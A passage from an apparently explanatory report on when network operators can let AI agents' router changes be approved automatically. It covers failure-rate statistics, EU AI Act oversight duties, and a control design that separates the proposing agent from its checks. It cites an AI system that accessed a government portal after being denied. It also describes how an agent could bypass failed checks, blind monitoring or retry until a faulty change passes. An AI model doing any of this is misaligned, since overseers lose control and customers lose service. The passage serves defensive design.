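| 300 | 1% | 15 weeks |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 29 years |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3/n is inaccurate for so few changes. This row also applies to the Rogers change, where five successful phases would have been compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, even if all seven phases had been alike.

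One harmful change raises the limit to about 4.7/n. For an operator with one harmful change in 300, the limit is therefore about 1.6%, and getting it back to 1% takes about 475 changes in total with no second harmful one.

The rule assumes that future changes resemble past ones. If an operator switches to a new language model or starts using a new command, the old record may no longer apply. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed any harm. B's summary works until a link to a site fails, so the record could list it as harmless for months.

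How long a record must be depends on what a fault could do. Suppose an operator accepts an average of 1,000 customer-minutes of lost service per change, and assumes pessimistically that every harmful change does the worst possible damage. The record it needs is then

n = 3 × worst case / 1,000

If a fault can affect at most 10,000 customers for 3 minutes, the worst case is 30,000 customer-minutes, and a record of 90 harmless changes is enough to justify automatic approval. An outage like Rogers', with 12 million customers offline for 26 hours, comes to almost 19 billion customer-minutes and would require a record of 56 million harmless changes. No operator will ever have that many comparable changes, so when a fault could take down the whole network, the operator has to limit the possible damage before a clean record can justify automatic approval.

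### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under the same article, they should also remain aware of automation bias, the over-trust seen in the flight and mammography experiments. A company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

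Certain biometric identification systems are the only ones for which the Act requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, and at least two people must normally do so. A network operator could therefore supervise changes from a distance and comply without approving each one, as long as its staff can really intervene.

The high-risk list includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes internet exchange points, data centres and public communications networks. The Act's introductory text describes safety components narrowly, as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or people's health and safety, and gives fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example. An agent that balances traffic between two links probably isn't a safety component, but one that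 keeps emergency calls working during an overload might be, and its operator would need legal advice.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on this list. The amending law took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Keeping the proposer away from the checks

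Automatic approval can be trusted only to the extent that whatever checks a change is separate from whoever proposes it. Pearce mentions an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after its request had been denied. An agent with a login to the routers could likewise deploy a change that had failed its checks, even if instructed not to, so its permissions have to prevent this.

1. A person approves the specification, and software stores it where the proposing agent can read it but not edit it.
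2. The agent tries its ideas on a copy of the snapshot and submits the exact commands it proposes. It has no login for the real routers.
3. A separate service runs the checks. If they pass, it signs a record with hashes of the commands, specification and snapshot, along with the version of the verifier.
4. Deployment software, which alone can log in to the routers, accepts only commands that match a signed record. If anything has changed since the check, it refuses.
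5. Any edit to the specification, the checks, the risk ratings or the list of automatically approved classes needs a person's approval.

The fifth rule must also cover network changes that would weaken the safeguards, such as an access list that blocks monitoring traffic. The checks would keep running but would receive no reports of problems.

The agent can also get a faulty change through without altering the checks if it tries often enough. If each faulty proposal has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will pass. The operator should therefore limit the number of attempts and reserve some checks for a final run, keeping their details hidden from the agent. A change that fails the final run should go to a person, because sending it back to the agent would let the agent retry against the hidden checks as it does against the others.

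These precautions also apply to human engineers, who may be tempted to weaken a test late at night when it is the only thing blocking a change.

### A decision table

The table below is a synthesis of the evidence above, not an industry standard. All three cases assume that the proposer can't alter the checks.

| Decision | When it is appropriate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | All of these are true: the board has approved the class in advance and it has a named owner; an authorised request fills in a fixed specification; the twin has proved accurate for this class; a fault would affect few customers and rollback would restore service within minutes; the clean record is long enough for the worst case | Opening one port for one customer at site F |
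| Human approval of the specification only | The twin is accurate for this class and the possible harm is limited and reversible, but the intended effect is new or the clean record is still too short | Connecting site E to router B, then announcing the summary from B |
| Human approval of the change | Any of these is true: a fault could affect the whole network; rollback might not restore service; the twin doesn't cover the commands or has an unexplained mismatch; the change affects the checks, the monitoring or engineers' emergency access | Deleting a filter between BGP and OSPF |

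Anyone approving a change in the last row should still have the results of every check the twin can run, including a list of the predicted differences. If the twin doesn't cover that class of change, the evidence has to come from a laboratory or emulator test.

A good record can move a class of changes from the second row to the first, but it can't move one out of the third, because that row's conditions depend on the size of the harm and the limits of the checks. A class that causes harm should leave the first row immediately, and its owner should decide when it returns.

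Under these rules, the original change to router B would need only one human decision, which is whether to approve the specification for sharing the load. Once someone approved it, the verifier would reject the new line without a board meeting.
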